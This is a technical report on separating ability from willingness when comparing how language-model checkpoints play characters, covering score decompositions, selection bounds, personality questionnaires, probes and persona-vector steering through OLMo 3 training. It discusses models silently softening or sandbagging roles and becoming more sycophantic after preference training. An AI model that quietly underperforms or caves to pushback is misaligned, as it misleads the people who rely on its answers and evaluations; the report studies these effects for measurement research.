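# Telling ability from willingness when comparing how language-model checkpoints role-play

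## Why one role-play score cannot show what changed between checkpoints

Developers train a language model, a program that predicts text, in stages. Along the way they save copies of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Researchers compare checkpoints to find out what a stage of training did to the model. One way is to prompt each checkpoint to play a character, such as a patient nurse or a cruel landlord, and have a second language model, the LLM judge, score the result against written criteria. If the later checkpoint scores lower, training may have made the model worse at playing characters, or it may have made the model decline parts it could play well, and the score alone does not show which.

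### From base model to assistant

The first and longest stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. To continue a story well, the model has to predict what the story's characters would say next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore likens a base model to an author, and calls the characters it learns to simulate personas. In this report, a persona is any character or set of traits that a prompt asks a model to adopt.

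A base model has had no training in taking turns or following instructions. If asked to play a pirate, it may write a list of further requests instead of playing the part. Researchers therefore write the beginning of a text and have the model continue it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, gave base models an opening in which a speaker had to describe itself. But an early and a late checkpoint may then receive differently worded prompts, which adds a difference between them besides training.

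Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a common sequence. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer the better of two candidate answers (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Last is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns reward for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem. Ettinger and colleagues released their checkpoints from every stage so that outsiders can compare them.

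A "base" checkpoint may already have seen a fair number of instructions, so the distinction between it and later checkpoints is less clear than the names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately mixed instructions and worked-out reasoning into the middle of base training to prepare the model for later training.

### Incoherence, refusal and softening

A checkpoint can score badly because it cannot stay in role. Asked to play a landlord, it might write two lines as the landlord, then write the tenant's reply, then drift into a property listing. This incoherence is typical of base models. It is a failure of ability, which here means how well a model can play a persona when nothing in its training holds it back.

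Post-trained checkpoints more often fail in other ways. One is refusal, an open statement that the model will not do what the prompt asks. Another is softening, in which the model plays a milder version of the part with no notice of the change. For example, a model playing a cruel landlord still raises the rent, but apologizes and offers a payment plan. The judge reads a fluent, complete answer and marks the character as weakly drawn. Both bear on willingness, which is how far a model engages with a persona it is able to play. The term describes behavior and does not imply that the model wants anything.

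Developers can train a model to hold back. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI taught models to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which stays at a general level when the company's rules bar full detail. The reward during reinforcement learning is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so an unsafe answer gets no reward and a curt refusal gets little. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. A checkpoint trained this way might refuse far less often than its predecessor while holding back just as much, so a falling refusal rate is weak evidence that the model has become more willing.

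Softening, as the word is used here, leaves things out without saying so, unlike some safe-completions. Developers care about this difference too. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage in which the AI company Anthropic asks its model Claude to be open about not helping, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". A judge that checks only for phrases of refusal will miss this kind of sandbagging.

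The wording of a refusal also doesn't show whether a model is unable or unwilling. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, often said it could not draw pictures out of text characters, although it could. People likewise say they "can't" come to a party when they don't want to. If a checkpoint replies that it cannot play a villain, it might be unable to or just be declining politely.

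Psychologists have a similar problem with human judges, and their standard solution is signal detection theory, which Laubrock applies to language models. The theory uses the rates of correct detections and false alarms to separate a judge's sensitivity (how well they can tell signal from noise) from their criterion (how readily they give one answer rather than the other). For example, a doctor who reports few tumors may have poor eyesight or may be reluctant to report them. A role-play score is only one number, so no analysis of it can recover both sensitivity and criterion.

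A drop in a role-play score can reflect lower ability or lower willingness. Post-training is commonly thought to narrow the range of characters a model will play, which would be a change in willingness. Marks and colleagues hold that it refines one persona in particular, the Assistant, which is compatible with the others remaining available. A lower score alone doesn't show narrowing, because a checkpoint would also score lower if it had only become worse at writing fiction or keeping track of long scenes. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports falling villain scores in finished models, and these could also reflect either ability or willingness.

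### Engagement times quality

Suppose the judge scores each performance from 0 to 1 and gives every refusal a 0. The average score over all prompts is then a product:

score = share of prompts engaged with × average quality when engaged, or S = E × Q.

"Engaged" means that the checkpoint attempted the part, however badly. An incoherent attempt counts as low-quality engagement because the judge can see the failure in the text. The StrongREJECT score for harmful answers is structured the same way, with refusals set to zero.

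The following numbers are invented.

| Invented checkpoint | Share engaged (E) | Quality when engaged (Q) | Score (E × Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Later | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

Between the two checkpoints, engagement fell by almost half and quality nearly doubled, so the overall score shows no change. The early checkpoint attempts almost every role but plays them poorly, while the later one plays roles well but declines half of them.

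The change between two checkpoints splits up in the same way. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, uses the split on a test of social bias, where the two factors are how often a checkpoint answers and how often its answers follow a stereotype. Carried over to role-play, with 0 marking the early checkpoint and 1 the later one, it reads

ΔS = Q₀ΔE + E₁ΔQ.

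For the invented pair, the first term is 0.40 × (−0.45) = −0.18 and the second is 0.50 × 0.36 = +0.18, so they cancel. Han stresses that the equation is algebra and holds for every model, so only the sizes of the terms are findings. Those sizes depend partly on how the changes are weighted. Weighting the change in engagement by the later checkpoint's quality, and the change in quality by the early checkpoint's engagement, is equally valid and gives −0.342 and +0.342. Because the two weightings give terms of different sizes, though with the same signs, publishing E and Q themselves is safer than quoting a percentage of the change that is "due to" engagement.

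This arithmetic still can't separate ability from willingness when a model softens its performance. A softened performance counts as engaged, so it lowers Q but not E, which reflects only refusals. The later checkpoint's 0.76 might come from a moderately skilled model playing the role as fully as it can, or from a highly skilled one holding back. Q measures ability alone only when no performance has been softened.

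### Why quality on accepted prompts misleads

Discarding refusals and comparing checkpoints on Q mismeasures ability whenever the discarded prompts differ from the ones that are kept. Q still describes the answers that pass the filter, and similar averages are common, often for good reason. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, average helpfulness over safe answers only, to avoid mixing quality with safety, which they report separately.

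In another invented example, two checkpoints receive the same prompts, half asking for mild characters and half for severe ones. The selective checkpoint refuses all the severe parts and scores 0.9 on the mild ones. The willing checkpoint plays every part, scoring 0.9 on the mild ones and 0.5 on the severe ones. Averaged over accepted prompts, the selective checkpoint scores 0.9 and the willing one 0.7, even though they score the same on the mild parts, the only ones both played. The willing checkpoint's average is lower only because it includes the severe parts.

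Economists call this the selection problem, and their standard example is wages. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) studies the Job Corps, a large American job training program. People's earnings depend on whether they work and on their hourly wage, but wages can be observed only for those who have a job. If the program changes who has a job, comparing the wages of employed participants and employed non-participants compares different kinds of people. Assigning people to the program at random does not fix this, because the sorting into employment happens afterwards. In role-play, engagement corresponds to employment and quality to the hourly wage.

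Han points out that which questions a checkpoint answers depends on its training, so the two averages come from different sets of questions. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, warn that dropping refusals before a bias test can also remove the responses in which a model treats two groups differently. They recommend reporting the refusal rate next to the quality of the completed answers, with a third category for answers that open with a disclaimer and then comply. Reporting role-play results this way would at least show readers that the selective checkpoint's 0.9 comes from half the prompts.

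### Shared prompts and bounds

One fix is to compare checkpoints only on the prompts that all of them accept. In the example, these are the mild prompts, and the checkpoints tie at 0.9. This comparison is easier for researchers who study models than for economists. Lee cannot observe the same person both with and without the program, and so cannot see who would have had a job either way, whereas a researcher can give the same prompt to every checkpoint. Each prompt needs more than one try, because a model's answers vary and it may accept a prompt on one try and refuse it on another. The drawback is that the shared set can include only prompts that the most reluctant checkpoint accepts. Prompts for severe characters are likely to drop out first, and those are usually the characters that the comparison was about.

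The other repair keeps all the prompts and reports a range instead of a single number. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, the economist Manski (1988) proposed filling in every unseen outcome first with its lowest possible value and then with its highest. The true value must lie between the two results. He illustrated this with a survey of 106 homeless men in Minneapolis. Six months later, the interviewers could find only 64 of them, of whom 21 had a home. The rate for all 106 men was therefore between 21 in 106 (0.20), if none of the missing 42 had found a home, and 63 in 106 (0.59), if all of them had.

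For role-play scored from 0 to 1, the same reasoning gives

E × Q ≤ ability ≤ E × Q + (1 − E).

The width of the interval equals the share of prompts refused. The selective checkpoint's ability over all prompts is between 0.45, if it would score 0 on severe characters, and 0.95, if it would score 1 on them. The willing checkpoint's 0.7 is within that range, so we can't tell from these data which checkpoint is more able.

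The lower end of the interval is the ordinary score, with refusals counted as zero. Using that score to measure ability assumes that the checkpoint would have failed completely at every part it refused. If Q is used, the assumption is that the refused parts would have gone as well, on average, as the accepted ones. Manski notes that researchers made this second assumption almost universally until the early 1970s. The assumption looks doubtful for role-play, because the refused parts are likely to be the difficult ones.

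Bounds can still be useful when they are wide. In the first invented pair, where both scores were 0.38, the early checkpoint's ability lies between 0.38 and 0.43 and the later one's between 0.38 and 0.88. The later checkpoint is therefore somewhere between 0.05 less able and 0.50 more able overall. This rules out a large general loss of skill while engagement fell by 0.45, but the later checkpoint may still have lost skill only in the parts it now refuses.

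If a checkpoint softens its performance in roles it accepts, its true ability in those roles is higher than the judge's scores, so the interval's upper limit may be too low. The lower limit still holds. When a checkpoint refuses nine prompts in ten, the interval covers nine tenths of the scale. Narrowing it requires evidence from outside the refused prompts, which could come from a benign baseline, the same role-play task with a harmless character that a checkpoint has little reason to refuse or soften. Using this baseline assumes that skill at playing a harmless character, such as a nurse, is some evidence of skill at playing a harmful one, such as a poisoner.

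## Base models answering personality questionnaires

Comparing how a checkpoint plays a poisoner and a nurse only makes sense if it can play the nurse. Base models often can't, because they lose track of the task whatever the character is. Researchers can check for this by asking a model many questions while it plays a character and measuring whether its answers are consistent with each other. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did this with 18 models, six of them base models, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. A later version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

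Their main questionnaire has 300 statements, 60 for each of the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions) and openness to experience. The model rates from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes it. Psychologists test a questionnaire on many people, so the researchers had to turn one model into many respondents. They put a short self-description before each statement, such as one from someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. Combining 50 descriptions, five ways of introducing the statement and five wordings of the rating scale gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

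For each statement, the researchers took whichever of the five ratings the model made most probable, instead of letting it write freely. No model could refuse or go off task, so every model engaged with 100% of the prompts. A model could still soften a character by picking milder ratings.

### Cronbach's alpha

A talkative respondent should agree with "I talk a lot" and disagree with "I keep quiet". The second statement is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with it indicates less of the trait. Scorers therefore flip its ratings first, so a 5 becomes a 1. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that skipping this step makes the result artificially low.

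Cronbach's alpha then measures how far the answers to a set of statements rise and fall together across respondents:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single answers / variance of the total score),

where k is the number of statements. Suppose there are four statements and every rating is random, with 1 to 5 equally likely. Each answer has a variance of 2, and the four variances sum to 8. Because the answers are unrelated, the total score also has a variance of 8, and α = 4/3 × (1 − 8/8) = 0. Now suppose that each respondent gives the same rating to all four statements. The total is four times that rating, its variance is 16 × 2 = 32, and α = 4/3 × (1 − 8/32) = 1. Alpha falls below zero when answers tend to cancel out, so that the total varies less than it would with random answers.

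Serapio-García and colleagues called a trait's scores acceptably reliable if alpha and two related coefficients all reached 0.70. The table gives the range of alpha across the five traits for base models and instruction-tuned versions of the same size.

| Model (billions of weights) | Alpha, base version | Alpha, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (62) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
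| Llama 2 (7) | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Llama 2 (13) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Llama 2 (70) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Mistral (7) | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.29 to 0.53 |

For Google's two instruction-tuned PaLM models of this size, the three coefficients averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Mistral 7B Instruct failed the test even though its coefficients were about 2.7 times those of its base version. Reliability rose with size only in tuned models. The lowest alpha of the tuned PaLM models, for example, rose from 0.75 with 8 billion weights to 0.95 with 540 billion, while the largest Llama 2 base model was no more reliable than the smallest.

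A second questionnaire on the same five traits gave similar results. In base models, scores for a trait on the two questionnaires were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.05 on average). The correlation was 0.28 in Mistral 7B Instruct and between 0.59 and 0.90 in the other tuned models.

### Random answers and biased ones

Most of the Llama 2 base models' alphas are about what random answers would produce, but PaLM's are not. An alpha of −0.55 is far from zero, and the other two coefficients were above 0.90 for every trait, so PaLM's answers had some pattern that didn't match the traits.

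One possible explanation is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the statement. If some prompt wordings raise all of a model's ratings and others lower them all, a wording that raises them will make the model agree more with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". These changes cancel once the second rating is flipped for scoring. The neuroticism scale has 33 statements keyed one way and 27 the other. If a uniform shift were the only thing changing the answers, alpha would be −0.68, or 0.59 if the split were 36 to 24. The same bias could therefore produce both negative and middling values like PaLM's, though nobody has shown that it did.

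Response bias can also make a model look reliable. For *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 29 scales and tasks to 56 post-trained models. Alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 when all or nearly all items were scored in the same direction, but fell to around zero or below when the items were balanced. On the Big Five, Meyer and colleagues attributed 81–90% of the differences between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people.

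This is a serious objection to much of the research on model personality, but answering without regard to the question's content is a poor explanation for the tuned models' results in the table.

The 300-statement questionnaire is nearly balanced, so a uniform bias can't lift alpha much above 0.59. The tuned PaLM and Llama 2 models scored higher than that on every trait. The studies also differ in that Meyer and colleagues compared models with each other, each in its default state, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model's answers under 1,250 prompts. A model might have little personality of its own and still answer consistently when a prompt supplies a character, which is all that role-play needs.

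### Turning traits up and down

Serapio-García and colleagues next tried to set each trait to one of nine levels, a method that can also be used to build propensity scales. They combined 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" in prompts that could describe someone as anything from extremely introverted to extremely extraverted. They left out all six base models because the models' answers were too unreliable, so the experiment didn't test whether a base model would follow such prompts.

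In eleven of the twelve tuned models, the requested level and the resulting score correlated at 0.80 or more on average. The models differed much more in how far their scores moved. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in the largest PaLM model, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting all five traits at once was harder. In the smallest tuned PaLM model, the agreeableness score moved from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set that trait alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five.

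The smallest Llama 2 chat model passed the reliability test, but its neuroticism score ranged only from 2.97 when asked to be extremely calm to 3.50 when asked to be extremely anxious. This narrow range is more likely due to limited ability than to unwillingness. Reluctance to play an unpleasant character could explain why the score rose no higher than 3.50, but not why it fell no lower than 2.97, since playing a calm character is harmless. The calm prompt therefore serves as a small benign baseline.

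### Reliability as an entry test

Suppose researchers ask a base model and its tuned successor to answer as an extremely disagreeable person, and both score 3 for agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 5. The tuned model may have toned down the character, while the base model may have answered at random. Random answers would also produce a score near 3, because the average of 60 random ratings falls between about 2.6 and 3.4 in 95% of cases.

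A reliability test can help separate ability from willingness. If a checkpoint fails it, its persona score isn't evidence about willingness, and researchers shouldn't use that score as the baseline for changes in willingness at later checkpoints. Passing shows only that a checkpoint's scores are steady enough to ask whether it is willing. The questionnaire should be balanced so that a biased model can't pass.

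The result also depends on the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues instructed base models to "respond in a way that matches this description", and the models might have done better with prompts rewritten as text to continue. Some base models also fail less badly. *MindShift* (2025) used the MMPI, a clinical personality questionnaire, and checked whether prompts describing a trait moved the scores in the expected direction. They did so 95–100% of the time for large tuned models, and models without instruction tuning were only about 4% less accurate on average. Moving a score in the right direction is easier than answering 60 statements consistently, but the result is a reason to test each base checkpoint instead of assuming that it will fail.

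A checkpoint that passes a questionnaire test may still role-play poorly, because picking a 5 for "talkative" takes much less skill than writing a talkative character's lines through a long scene. Serapio-García and colleagues had four large tuned models write social media posts in character and used separate software to rate the personality in the posts. The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, which is good evidence for short texts. Pengrui Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found less agreement in behavioral tasks. Instruction tuning made questionnaire answers steadier, but the answers did not reliably predict behavior, and giving a model a persona changed its answers far more dependably than its actions. The social media posts may have matched the questionnaires better because a post can express a trait just by using the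 right words.

### Probes and misread statements

Failing a questionnaire also doesn't show that a base model lacks the information it needs to answer. Laubrock tested this in November 2026 with simpler questions, comparing six base models' answers with the information in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt.

Laubrock used probes to read the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The researcher shows the model many statements known to be true or false and records the activations after each one. The probe learns a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements it was not trained on. If it sorts them correctly, the activations contain information about whether a statement is true, though the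 model may not use that information when it answers.

The statements were negated facts about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock compared the probabilities each model gave to the words "True" and "False" and computed the model's sensitivity, d′. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a negative value means the model rated false statements as truer than true ones. The highest possible d′ with these 748 pairs of statements was 4.54, and the probes reached it in all six base models. The models' own answers varied much more.

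| Model | Answers, base (d′) | Answers after SFT (d′) | Answers, final model (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The Apertus and OLMo 2 base models answered "False" almost every time. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones, which it sorted the wrong way round. The probe seems to have detected whether the city and country in a statement belong together, regardless of the "not", which is a likely reason for the models' poor ranking. Supervised fine-tuning corrected both models' answers. The Gemma results are less certain because those base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the two answer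 words.

Fine-tuning improved the models' answers partly by changing how they used information they already had. When Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into its base version, halfway through the network and only at the positions after the statement, the base model's answers became as good as the fine-tuned model's. But fine-tuning had also changed how OLMo 2 encoded the statement. Copying only the activations at the statement's positions, a few layers earlier, transferred 82% of the improvement.

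If the same holds for role-play, a base model could represent a character well and still play it badly. Its score could then jump after fine-tuning even if it had not learned anything about the character or become more willing to play it. This is an analogy, since Laubrock studied judgments rather than personas.

Post-training did not always help. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged the negated statements perfectly, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse after post-training. On statements about miscellaneous facts, most models changed little. OLMo 2 went from 1.79 to 1.84, and the probe of its base version reached only 2.15, so the base model had little unused information for post-training to bring out.

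Post-training made models worse at a third task, in which Laubrock asked them whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. The training data may explain why post-training affected the tasks differently. A search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true and none to judge who wrote a text.

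Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labeled news articles. Its d′ on a separate set of newspaper texts rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On short chat messages, the same training lowered its d′ to −0.58, although a probe could still separate the messages with a d′ of 1.32. The model had learned to rely on features that are signs of AI writing in news but were signs of human writing in these chats.

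## Tracing four traits through the training of OLMo-3

Laubrock's probes found information about true and false statements in base models that the models' answers did not show. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for personas instead. They used the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, the family whose intermediate checkpoints Ettinger and colleagues released. They studied 17 checkpoints from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The earliest pretraining checkpoint had been trained on 4.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the last on 6.1 trillion.

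The four traits were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor. Humor is harmless, so it can serve as a baseline for the other three.

Researchers usually draw out such traits with a system prompt such as "You are an evil assistant". To suit base models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a man called Alex in the third person and had the model continue a hypothetical about him. For the evil trait, the description presents Alex as intent on causing harm, and the hypothetical begins "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". An opposite description presents him as kind and principled. Five descriptions and 20 situations gave 100 generations per trait.

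### Persona vectors and steering

A persona vector is the difference between two averages. The researchers recorded the model's activations at one layer while it wrote, and averaged them over each text. They then averaged over all the texts in which Alex showed the trait, did the same for the texts in which he showed its opposite, and subtracted:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite.

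Anything the two sets of texts share, such as English grammar and Alex's name, mostly cancels out, leaving a direction associated with the trait.

Steering means adding this direction to the activations as the model writes. The test prompts were 20 new situations with no description of Alex's character, and at every token the researchers changed the activations h to

h + c × μ × v/‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction. The average length of the steered model's activations is μ, and c sets the strength of the push. Usually c is 0.5, which makes the push half as long as a typical activation. The push is scaled by μ because activations change greatly in size during pretraining. A push of length 20 would be half the size of the activations in a checkpoint where they average 40, but twice their size in one where they average 10, and could make the second checkpoint write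 nonsense.

An LLM judge scored the resulting texts for the trait from 0 to 100. The steering effect is the average score with steering minus the average without it. Random directions of the same length had effects near zero, as did vectors computed from texts with shuffled labels. The real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger, so merely disturbing the model does not explain them.

### Incoherent or out of character

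Before computing a vector, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the judge score each text separately for the trait and for coherence, and they kept only texts that scored above 50 on both. The separate scores distinguish a checkpoint that failed to express the trait from one that failed to write coherently.

After 4.2 billion tokens, the model's texts were incoherent for all four traits. After 8.4 billion, the texts for evil and humorous were coherent but did not show the trait, while those for sycophantic and impolite were still incoherent. The first usable vectors for evil, sycophantic and impolite came at 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The first for humorous came at 21 billion, with an effect of 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

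With a single trait score, gibberish and a fluent story about a kind Alex would both count as failures to play an evil Alex. Separating them helps most with base models, where a fluent story about an Alex without the requested trait probably reflects a lack of ability. In a post-trained model, the same result could also come from refusal or softening, and neither filter separates these causes.

A vector describes only the texts that passed the filters, so a checkpoint that rarely plays the part could yield as good a vector as one that plays it reliably. This seems to have happened. The pass rate, the share of texts that show the trait when prompted, generally rose during pretraining, but the steering effect did not rise with it. The evil vector from the checkpoint at 63 billion tokens moved that checkpoint by 20.0 points, compared with 16.5 for the vector from the final base model.

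Moskvoretskii and colleagues also got the final base model to write evil texts by changing the prompt format, giving it dialogues and short stories to continue.

| Format of the prompt | Texts passing the filters | Average steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Alex | 72% | 12.8 |
| Story | 28% | 12.2 |
| Dialogue | 14% | 9.9 |

The model looks five times as able to play an evil character, judging by pass rate, when the prompts use descriptions instead of dialogues. The weights are the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from the prompts.

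### Early vectors in the final model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied the vectors from pretraining to the fully post-trained model. They conclude that post-training inherits these directions rather than creating them. The evidence for this is good for vectors from late in pretraining. The evil vector from the final base model raised the post-trained model's evil score by 11.3 points.

The earliest vectors had much weaker effects. The evil vector from 12.6 billion tokens raised the score by a statistically significant but negligible 0.09 points out of 100. The impolite vectors had no significant effect until 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining. Only sycophancy had a noticeable effect from the start, at 4.7 points. The 0.22% figure therefore describes when a vector can steer the checkpoint it came from, while the ability to steer the finished model mostly came far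 later.

The early vectors also point in rather different directions from the late ones. Their cosine similarity to the final base model's vectors started at about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

### Steering effects after each stage

The appendix reports two sets of results for the post-trained checkpoints, one using each checkpoint's own vector and the other using the final base model's vector for all of them.

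| Trait | Source of the vector | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Each checkpoint | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Evil | Final base model | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | Each checkpoint | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophantic | Final base model | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | Each checkpoint | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Impolite | Final base model | 38.1 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
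| Humorous | Each checkpoint | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| Humorous | Final base model | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

In the first row, supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the effect of steering toward evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues doubt that the trait itself changed and think the rise "likely reflects easier extraction from instruction-tuned models". A model that follows instructions better writes clearer examples of an evil Alex, which give a cleaner vector and so a larger measured effect. Ability is again being confused with willingness, even though this method uses the model's activations rather than its answers.

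Keeping the vector fixed removes this source of error, and the results partly support their explanation. The rise at SFT disappears for sycophantic, shrinks from 18 points to about 1 for humorous, and shrinks by about half for evil. Some of the remaining rise for evil may come from the test, because the researchers gave the post-trained models chat prompts and a slightly stronger push toward evil (0.55 instead of 0.50). But if fine-tuning changes how the model represents a trait, a fixed vector fits it less well, and the effect shrinks even if the trait is as strong as before.

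The drop in impoliteness at SFT also looks different with a fixed vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the drop to the polite example answers used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's own vector moved its impoliteness by only 2.5 points, but the base model's vector moved it by 20.0. The test with the base model's vector used a later layer and a stronger push, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the fine-tuned model could evidently write rudely, and it may just have supplied poor examples of rudeness when prompted for them.

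Moskvoretskii and colleagues' main conclusion about post-training is that it suppresses personas mostly during DPO. The evidence is strong for the evil trait. They applied 15 evil vectors from different points in pretraining to both the SFT and DPO versions, and every one had less effect after DPO. The same is true of all 15 impolite vectors.

Their explanation, that DPO introduced "preference signals against harmful content", is less convincing, because with the base model's vector, the effect fell by 51% for humorous and 48% for evil. DPO may simply have made the model harder to steer overall. The safety scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for these checkpoints (89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after RLVR) don't point to a change specific to harm either.

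The researchers repeated the work on Apertus 8B, another open model, and the effect was more selective. The last base vector moved the post-trained version's score by 4.5 points for evil, but by 29.8 for sycophantic and 28.7 for impolite. Part of this gap must come from the weaker push they used for evil (0.3, against 0.5 and 0.7 for the other two). They also had only one post-trained version of Apertus, so they couldn't tell which stage was responsible.

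Sycophancy doesn't fit the conclusion about DPO. In the table, its effect falls at DPO with either kind of vector, but 13 of the 15 pretraining vectors had more effect after DPO than before. The figures for each checkpoint's own vector are also unstable. The sycophancy effect fell from 36.2 to 16.2 between the last two checkpoints sampled from pretraining, which are less than 1% of training apart. This is a larger drop than at DPO.

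The model's behavior moved in the opposite direction from the trend in the table. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked checkpoints of the same model 1,000 factual questions that they answered correctly, then pushed back with lines such as "That's wrong!" The share of answers that flipped rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

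A tendency can grow while the steering effect shrinks, because the effect is the difference between scores with and without steering. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 10 for sycophancy without steering and 50 with it, and a later checkpoint scores 30 and 56. The effect has fallen from 40 to 26, although the later model is more sycophantic in both conditions. The two studies also define sycophancy differently, since Blank and colleagues counted only reversed answers.

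Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the DPO data. Much of the data taught OLMo 3 to prefer answers from a large Qwen model to answers from a small one, and the large one gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in that part of the data, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. They found no examples of a model giving in to pushback in the data. DPO can therefore shift a trait toward that of the model whose answers are preferred, even when the preference data contains no examples of the trait. Humor may have declined for a similar reason, though that is a guess.

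### The instruct and reasoning branches

OLMo 3 splits into two branches, each with its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct branch, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues used, answers directly, while the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) compared how steerable the two branches are, using honesty as the trait.

To steer a model, Clark's method trains a small adjustment to its weights instead of averaging activations. The training data are 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differ only in the word "honest" or "dishonest". Reversing the adjustment's sign should move the activations in the opposite direction. The test was 1,360 moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers. The score, Steering F1, credits answers that flip as intended, subtracts those that flip the wrong way, and penalizes flips on unrelated questions, such as whether to choose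 blue or red. It is zero if wrong flips equal or outnumber right ones.

| Checkpoint | Instruct, steering | Instruct, prompting | Think, steering | Think, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.8 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Final | 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

Steerability fell throughout the Instruct branch. In the Think branch, it fell at DPO and then recovered. Clark suggests that safety training installs filters that block persona changes, and that training on reasoning preserves a more flexible internal structure.

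The data for the last stage fit this poorly. The prompts that Ettinger and colleagues list for reinforcement learning cover precise instruction following, math, coding and general chat in both branches, with no separate safety category in either. The differences are also small, with all six steering scores within about 6 points of each other. In Clark's experiments on other models, the standard deviation across training runs with different random seeds was typically 5 to 7 points, and the OLMo 3 scores have no such measure. The fall at DPO in both branches agrees with the results for evil, but the Think branch's recovery could be chance.

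Prompts can change a model's answers even where the result for prompting is zero. After SFT, prompting the Instruct model to be honest or dishonest flipped 15.2% of its answers as intended and 5.3% the wrong way. After DPO, it flipped 3.3% as intended and 7.4% the wrong way.

At least part of the failure of prompting, which Clark takes as a sign that the model resists dishonest personas, looks like trouble applying any persona to a dilemma. On dilemmas about honesty, the final Think model's average score was 0.3 with no persona and −0.4 when prompted to be dishonest, but it was also −0.4 when prompted to be honest. The honest persona is a benign baseline, so resistance to dishonesty does not seem to explain the lower score there.

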